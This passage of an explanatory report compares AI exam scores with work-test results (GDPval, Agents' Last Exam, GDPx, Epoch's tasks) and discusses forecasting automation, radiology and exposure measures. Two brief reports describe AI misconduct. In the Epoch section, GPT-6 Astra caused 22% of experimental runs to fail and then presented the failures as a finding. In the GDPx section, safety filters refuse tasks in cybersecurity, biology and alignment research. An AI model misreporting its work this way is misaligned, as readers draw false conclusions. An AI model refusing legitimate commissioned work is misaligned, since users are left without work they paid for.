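The percentage is less reliable. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Instructions also affected the win rate, which rose by five percentage points for GPT-5 when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work carefully and look at its documents as images.

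*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 freelance projects, most of them from the online marketplace Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The freelancers had spent a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on each project, and the median price was $200. Evaluators compared the AI's product with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

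The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards.

They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. That sounds far better than the 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree on

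0.975² + 0.025² = 95%

of them. The agreement figure therefore doesn't show that evaluators could reliably pick out the few good results.

Both tests compare the AI's product with a professional's, so differences in grading can explain only part of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. The freelance projects are about four times as long on average, and far more of them involve design, video or 3D models. GDPval has more of the writing and office work that models were already good at. Developers have since replaced all the models involved, so neither score reflects what AI can do today.

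### Agents' Last Exam and its two scores

Despite its name, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a work test rather than a licensing exam, and it is the broadest one. It had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields when it came out in June 2026, though 323 tasks were still awaiting a final quality check. More than 250 experts contributed, mostly by uploading past projects that had taken them days or weeks.

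A task goes through several steps:

1. An expert submits the request, the input files, the finished product and a way to grade it.
2. Reviewers accept the proposal, reject it or send it back for changes.
3. Engineers set up a virtual computer with the software that the job needs, and try the task out.
4. A committee of experts checks the reference answer and the grading.
5. The AI system works on the virtual computer for up to five hours. A program then compares its output with the reference answer, which the system cannot see.

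Many tasks have a condition that the system must meet before it gets any credit. For instance, a system that plans the path of a cutting machine gets zero if the tool would crash, however accurate the rest of the path is. To limit contamination, Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of the tasks.

At launch, the best system was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, a program that lets a model use a computer. It fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 59.3% for the new model, so performance appears to have more than doubled in three months.

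The two figures come from nearly the same tasks but use different scoring. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the archived leaderboard of a company that helps fund the test, gives both kinds of score on 147 public tasks, compared with 152 at launch:

| Model | Tasks fully passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% |
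| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% |

OpenAI's 59.3% includes partial credit, while the 24.0% from June does not. On the same scoring, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 by about 8 percentage points in tasks fully passed, or 11 points with partial credit. That is quick progress for a few months, but much less than the headline figures suggest. One can also calculate how GPT-6 Astra did on the tasks it failed, where its average score was

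(59.3 − 34.2) / (100 − 34.2) = 38%.

A typical failure was thus well short of a nearly finished product.

Scores from a later version of the test are also hard to compare with earlier ones. On the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, GPT-6 Astra fully passed 42.6%, up from 34.2% on the older set. The model had the same name both times, so most of that rise probably comes from the change of tasks. The highest result Snorkel AI lists for the new version is 47.5%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fair comparison for that figure is GPT-6 Astra's 42.6%, not the 24.0% from June. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% on the new version, according to Snorkel AI.

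Progress is clearer in the hardest tasks and in cost. At launch, no system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 later passed six. GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% of all the tasks for an estimated $21 in total, while GPT-5.5 passed 26.6% for $602.

Sun and colleagues found that in about three-quarters of its failures, Claude Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They attribute these failures mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but AI systems often wrote their own small programs instead of using it. Knowing which software an engineer would use for a job, and how, is professional knowledge that a written exam may never test.

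### GDPx and Epoch's own work

Agents' Last Exam was designed to cover the economy broadly. The research firm SemiAnalysis chose a narrower range for GDPx, which it launched on 1 November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the benchmark concentrates on fields where the most powerful models should be worth their price. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and trading, and leave out industries such as government and real estate.

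The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

Part of the shortfall comes from refusals. In cybersecurity, biology and research on AI alignment, safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task, which counts against it in the main ranking. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that omits those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. The main ranking is more useful to a biotechnology company that wants to use the model, because a refused task is still undone. The second is better for judging what the model is able to do, although the partial credit also raises its scores.

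SemiAnalysis made the tasks hard so that future models would have room to improve. A score of 19.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do about a fifth of the work in these fields. Different tasks from the same fields could have produced almost any score.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In February, one Epoch researcher had tried to hand over his tasks to AI and failed completely. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist requirements on average.

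Epoch would still have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models being tested to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. A reader who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, however well it scored on the checklist.

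In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models, none of which met the standard for an Epoch employee.

This result partly depends on which tasks are in the test. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test maker keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, AI will always fail the ones that are left. The removed task is more informative for a forecast, because in that case a test result led to automation.

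Eleven tasks from one research institute are far too few to represent office work in general. Epoch's approach has the advantage that the graders knew what they would accept from a colleague, which outside graders can only guess.

### Do exam scores rank AI systems as work tests do?

To test predictive validity for AI, researchers would correlate exam scores with work test scores across many models. They do not seem to have published such a correlation for professional exams and broad work tests. The closest result covers only law, where accuracy at reciting German statutes correlated at 0.92 with scores for legal opinions.

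OpenAI's announcement allows a rough calculation with two exam-like academic tests. GPQA Diamond has hard multiple-choice science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects. Agents' Last Exam, the work test from Berkeley, is scored with partial credit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests practical computer tasks that the model does by typing commands.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
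|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | – | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – | 53.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 55.5% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | – | 55.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 48.7% | 44.5% |

The correlations range from strongly negative to strongly positive. GPQA Diamond correlates with Agents' Last Exam at 0.90, but only four models have both scores, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to nearly 1. GPQA Diamond's correlation with Terminal-Bench across six models is −0.18, or 0.31 without Gemini 3.8 Flash. Humanity's Last Exam correlates with Agents' Last Exam at −0.79, based on only three models.

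We can learn little from a handful of leading models, and these results don't establish that better exam scores make a model worse at work. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash gives reason for caution about relying on exam scores, because it had the second-best score on the science questions and by far the worst on the practical tasks.

A study with more models could still give a misleading answer, because nearly all scores rise over time. Suppose that each model's exam score and work score both consist of a shared trend plus strengths peculiar to that model and test. Over two years, the trend has a standard deviation of 10 points. The peculiar strengths have a standard deviation of 3 points on each test, and those on the exam have nothing to do with those on the work test. The correlation across all the models is then

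10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.92.

Among models released in the same month, the trend is the same for all, and the correlation between exam scores and performance on job tasks is 0. A firm could use the exam to confirm that this year's models are better than those of two years ago, but not to choose between two current ones.

Saturation has the opposite effect. On MedQA's 1,273 medical licensing questions, chance alone moves a score of 95% by about 0.6 percentage points. If the real differences between the leading models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the reliability of the differences in their scores is only about

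0.5² / (0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.41.

A true correlation of 0.8 with performance on a work test would then appear as

0.8 × √0.41 = 0.51,

even if the work test were perfectly reliable. On an exam where every model scored 100%, there would be no correlation to calculate at all.

A study could report a high correlation because it mixed old and new models, or a low one because it used an easy exam. To avoid both problems, researchers would have to compare models released at about the same time, using a new exam on which their scores still differ. They would also need many models, which is hard when only a few companies make the leading ones.

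Which model scores higher also depends on the kind of work. Epoch combines many AI tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. When only software engineering tests count, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so a single exam score cannot predict both rankings.

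Even work tests may rank models differently. In Snorkel AI's results for v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4%, but on GDPx, Opus scored 12% and Carbon 10.9%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

A top rank also doesn't mean a model is good enough. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index in November, but neither met the institute's standard for an employee.

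### What the tests leave out

The assignments in work tests are usually much clearer than those in real jobs. In GDPval, the request contains everything the worker needs to know. An employee often has to find out what the boss wants, which files are current and who must approve the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its results got worse.

These tests also involve almost no other people. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication with others or a lot of tacit knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require human interaction. A test without clients cannot show whether an AI system would notice that a client is confused or has changed her mind. The medical trials give better evidence about that because real people took part in the conversations.

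The need for objective grading further narrows the choice of work. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues would reject designing a new role-playing game as a task, because a program cannot check whether the game is good. They would accept reproducing an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Work tests therefore share some of written exams' bias towards problems with a known answer.

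All of these tests cover only digital work. For GDPval, OpenAI counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Up to 40% of the work in these occupations may therefore be physical, and GDPval does not test it.

Broad coverage also means few tasks per occupation. Of the 122 public tasks in the new version of Agents' Last Exam, two are in law and two in education. Two tasks per field are too few to tell whether AI is better at legal work than at teaching, let alone which of a lawyer's tasks it can do. GDPval has at least 30 tasks per occupation, but experts graded only five per occupation in the published set. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) recommends that test makers cover more fields and skills, and grade in more detail. It also points out that test tasks often don't specify the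 activities needed to complete them. Without those details, it is hard to say which other tasks a result applies to.

Some of these tests' limits make AI look worse than it would be in practice. A freelancer can show a client a draft and correct what the client dislikes, but most of these tests grade the AI's first submission. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what would happen if experts had a model try each task, checked the result, and did the work themselves if the model's attempts were not good enough. In the scenarios they analysed, this could save time and money compared with an expert working alone, even with models that lost more than half of the blind comparisons.

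## Turning an exam result into a forecast for tasks

An exam result is more useful for forecasting single tasks than whole occupations. The forecaster has to work out which of an occupation's tasks the exam tests and find direct evidence about the rest. This evidence gives an estimate of what AI can do, but automation also depends on reliability, cost, liability and the law. AI beat doctors at finding pneumonia on X-rays in 2017, yet the United States has about 10% more radiologists than ten years ago.

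### Listing and checking the tasks

Forecasters usually start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, count 923 occupations and 18,796 combinations of an occupation and a task in version 30.2. From there the procedure has five steps:

1. List the occupation's tasks and estimate how much working time each takes. O\*NET surveys workers about how relevant and how frequent each task is, and researchers can convert the answers into rough shares of time.
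2. Mark the tasks that the written exam samples, using the exam's blueprint. A task counts if a question asks for roughly what a client or employer would ask for.
3. Look for a practical exam or work test that includes each of the other tasks.
4. Estimate, task by task, how often AI would produce a usable result. Mouchel and colleagues have a good rule for mixed tasks, which is to split the task into two to five parts and judge it by the part that takes the most time. Otherwise one small part that AI does well can make the whole task look easy.
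5. Multiply each estimate by the task's share of working time, and add up the results.

This table applies the procedure to a licensed accountant. The tasks are simplified and **the shares of time are made up**. The last column gives rough judgements based on the tests in the column before it.

| Task | Share of time (made up) | On the written exam? | Evidence about AI | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
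| Answering questions about tax and accounting rules | 15% | Yes | Passes the exams | 90–100% |
| Short bookkeeping tasks with clear instructions | 25% | Partly | Claude Opus 5 got all 20 attempts right | 80–100% |
| Month-end work with many contradictory files | 20% | Hardly | At most 2.6% of tasks right in all eight attempts | 5–20% |
| Audit working papers | 20% | Partly | Best model got 44% of tasks right in all eight attempts | 35–55% |
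| Questioning clients and explaining results | 15% | No | None in accounting, mixed in medicine | 10–70% |
| Inspecting stock and premises | 5% | No | Robots are still weak in unfamiliar places | 0–10% |

The low estimates add up to 43% of working time and the high estimates to 66%, whereas treating the exam pass as a forecast for the whole job would have given nearly 100%.

The table also helps in deciding what to test next. Work with clients takes up only 15% of the time, but it accounts for 9 of the 23 percentage points between the low and high totals. A trial with real clients would therefore improve this forecast far more than another exam would.

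Many occupations have no exam. For these, Staneva and colleagues suggest asking experts to list the occupation's most common tasks or taking them from O\*NET, so the procedure still works without the second step.

Its main weakness is the task list. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Exposure Scores* that a list of separate tasks leaves out what connects them, such as judgement, trust and relationships. An accountant going through a client's tax return may notice that the business is about to run out of cash, which no entry in the list covers. A list of today's tasks can also go out of date. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, mentions typewriter mechanics, who lost their work although nobody built a robot to repair typewriters.

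### How much a pass should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can do a certain task, and then learns that it has passed the matching exam. How much the forecaster should change this estimate depends on how often systems that can do the task pass the exam, compared with systems that can't.

Say that 90% of the able systems pass and 20% of the unable ones do. Of 100 such systems, 30 can do the task and 27 of those pass. Of the other 70, 14 pass. The chance that a system which passed can do the task is

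27 / (27 + 14) = 66%.

Now suppose that the exam has become easy for AI, so that 98% of able systems pass and 90% of unable ones do too. The same calculation gives

29.4 / (29.4 + 63) = 32%,

so the pass has hardly changed the forecast. A fail would change it a lot:

0.6 / (0.6 + 7) = 8%.

These rates are invented, but the second pair probably describes many exams today, since even the weakest of fourteen models passed the US medical licensing questions in September. Written exams may still be worth running on small, cheap models, because some of those models will fail.

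A pass multiplies the odds that a system can do the task by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1.09 in the second. If 80% of able systems and 5% of unable ones pass a work test, the ratio is 16, and a pass would raise the forecast from 30% to 87%. The ratio also depends on the task. A hard tax exam may separate systems that can answer tax questions from those that can't, yet be almost useless for predicting which of them can calm an angry client.

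AI systems that pass one exam usually pass others, so a second pass adds much less evidence than the first. If a system passes two exams, each with a ratio of 4.5, multiplying by both ratios gives 90%, which is too high because it treats the second pass as independent of the first.

Nobody knows the real pass rates yet, because researchers have barely begun to compare AI systems' results on professional exams with their results on the matching job tasks. For now, a forecaster should try several plausible pairs of rates and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

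### Exams as early signals

A pass could still be a useful early signal if AI tended to master the matching tasks a predictable time later. Staneva and colleagues list studies from 2023 in which GPT-4 passed American exams in law, accounting and medicine. For three tasks in those fields, later tests found that AI had at least roughly matched professionals:

| Task | AI passed the exam | AI matched professionals at the task | Delay |
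|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end accounting tasks (simplified) | 2023 | Spring 2025 | About 2 years |
| Legal research reports | 2023 | 2025 | Under 3 years |
| Interviewing patients by text and suggesting diagnoses | 2023 | April to November 2025 | Under 3 years |

Only the accounting delay was measured by giving the same tasks to successive generations of models. The other two delays are upper limits, because AI may have been good enough before anyone ran those tests.

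There are only three cases, and they all start with the same model in the same year, so they can't show whether the delay is shrinking. To find out, researchers would need exams that AI first passed at different times and repeated tests of the matching work. The written part of the top-level exam for financial analysts would be a candidate, because GPT-4 failed it and newer models pass.

The table also includes only tasks that AI has mastered, which makes the delay look shorter than it is. More than three years after GPT-4 passed the accounting exams, AI still couldn't reliably do month-end work with files that contradict each other. The delay for that task is already longer than any in the table, and its final length is unknown.

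AI can sometimes do a job task before it can pass a related exam. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. It was trained on more than 100,000 X-rays but could not answer written questions about them. Someone using medical exam results to forecast what AI could do would have missed this ability for about six years, until AI passed such an exam.

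Written exams will also produce fewer early signals in future, because the leading systems have already passed most of them.

### From ability to automation

Anthropic compared the tasks language models could in theory speed up with the tasks people used its model Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's actual use covered only 33%. Language models should also be able to speed up authorising repeat prescriptions and passing the details to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this. The real gap is smaller because Claude is only one product, but the law, missing software and the need for human checks can all prevent people from using AI for tasks it could speed up.

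Checking matters because a firm has to count the whole cost of using AI:

cost with AI = AI's fee + checking + failure rate × cost of a person doing the task.

Suppose a person can prepare a set of audit papers for $100 and AI can attempt it for $5. The best model in the audit test got 69% of attempts right, so the failure rate is 31%. If checking costs $30 and finds every mistake, the total is

5 + 30 + 0.31 × 100 = $66,

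and the firm saves a third. If checking takes most of the time that the work itself would have taken, and costs $70, the total is $106 and the firm loses money. (All the dollar figures are invented.) Higher accuracy alone solves only part of the problem. At 99% accuracy and $70 for checking, the firm would still pay $76. The large savings come when it trusts the AI enough to check only a sample.

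### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, in May 2026, there were 7,469 open positions for radiologists, and their average pay had reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

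About half of radiologists in the United States use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. AI finds abnormalities, measures tumours and moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, adds that some systems draft a preliminary interpretation. But a doctor normally still reads the scan.

One reason is that models that test well have often done worse at other hospitals. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from elsewhere, where the equipment and patients differ. Of the models in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

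Breast screening shows that software can do well in trials without improving results in practice. In the 1990s, early software for spotting tumours on mammograms did well in controlled studies, and by 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002, clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Part of the problem was how doctors responded to the software. In a 2004 trial, specialists using it found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without it found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film was clear if the software didn't flag anything.

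Human test results can mislead in the same way. Mousa cites a study of 27 radiologists that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard set of mammograms and their accuracy on real patients' films. With so few people, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.4. But this was a practical exam in the task the radiologists did every day, so one would have expected a strong correlation.

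Checking AI's work also takes time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford notes that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to decide which flagged findings are real.

Use of an AI tool can rise quickly once insurers pay for it. AI can measure the plaque in a patient's heart arteries from a CT scan, but for much of 2025 doctors used it on only about 1% of such scans. Private insurers began to cover it in October 2025, and it got a permanent billing code in January 2026. Its share of claims rose from 1.90% in the last quarter of 2025 to 7.09% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). Better AI is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise in six months.

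Letting AI read scans alone is much harder because of liability and the law. American regulators require stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and one has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, is a rare exception. It has to reject blurred pictures, and its maker accepts liability for wrong results if the clinic follows the instructions.

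Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, claims that AI could already replace many radiologists. A commentary in AuntMinnie disputes this. There isn't enough evidence yet to tell who is right, because the rules also prevent a large trial.

The last obstacle is that jobs include tasks the exam doesn't test. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, discussed results with other doctors and taught trainees. The share spent on interpretation is probably higher for the many radiologists who now work from home. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only of image analysis.

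People often explain the shortage of radiologists by rising demand, since faster and cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists became much more productive and nobody lost their job. But demand alone probably can't explain what has happened since 2016. If AI took over all the image reading, 64% of the work would remain. The number of scans would have to rise by

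1 / 0.64 − 1 = 56%

to keep every radiologist busy. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. With that growth, hospitals would have needed about 20% fewer hours of radiologists' time. Radiologists are still in demand mainly because AI has not taken over the reading, so they could be more vulnerable than their employment figures suggest if the rules changed.

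### Exposure measures that do not use exams

Economists usually forecast AI's effect on work with exposure measures, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The best known comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

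The ratings depend heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues report that when other researchers had three newer models apply the same rules, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The score of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software also matters. Mouchel and colleagues built a similar index with seven models and adjusted it to match actual use of Claude. Their index counts fewer exposed workers than the original if those tasks score 0.5, but more if they score 0. Data can't settle which score is right, because the choice depends on how much credit to give software that nobody has built.

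The OECD (2026) published a measure that starts from abilities instead of tasks. It covers nine areas: language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Experts place AI on a five-level scale in each area, using test results where they exist and their own judgement elsewhere. The OECD then compares these levels with what about 900 occupations require. A small gap means high exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the results for some groups:

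| Occupations | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

In the OECD's index, lawyers are among the workers least exposed to AI, although AI has been passing the bar exam since 2023. The exam mainly tests knowledge, while the OECD also counts judgement and dealing with people, so the index is a useful check on forecasts based on exam results.

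Kitchen work comes out as highly exposed by this method, but Anthropic found almost no use of Claude by cooks or dishwashers. Part of the difference arises because a chatbot's records don't cover what robots do. The OECD's scales also describe the best that AI can do in each area, and there may be no single machine with all the abilities a kitchen needs. It is worth checking which set of ratings a result is based on, because the OECD completed the first set in November 2024 and planned an update for early 2026.

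Each kind of measure is suited to a different forecast:

| Measure | Basis | What it can help to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Task ratings | Judgements by people or AI | Which tasks are worth testing AI on |
| Patents | Similarity between patents and task descriptions | Where inventors are looking for uses |
| Observed use | Conversations with an AI system, matched to tasks | Where that system's customers may soon use it more |
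| OECD gap index | Nine ability scales | Which occupations come within reach if AI improves by one level |

Some of these measures agree closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 across occupations between a measure of exposure to language models and one that matches AI's abilities to those a job needs. But *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) points out that most measures rely on O\*NET and ignore differences between jobs within an occupation, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Older measures can disagree sharply. The ILO compares one from 2017, which rates low-paid jobs as the most exposed (a correlation of −0.56 with wages), with one from 2018, which rates high-paid jobs as the most exposed (0.54).

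None of this shows that the measures predict what happens to jobs, and the ILO advises against using them to forecast job losses. Anthropic found that the official forecast of job growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that Claude covered. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues alone showed no such relation. But Claude's users are not typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but have only 3.4% of American jobs. Adjusting for this shrank the relation with job growth by almost half. Both studies also compare one forecast with another, so even a perfect match would not show that either was right.

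Results for actual employment are mixed. In March 2026, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Lund and colleagues report that five exposure measures combined explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, far more than any single measure did. Even that is weak evidence of AI's effect. If exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT existed, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports, something else caused at least part of the decline.
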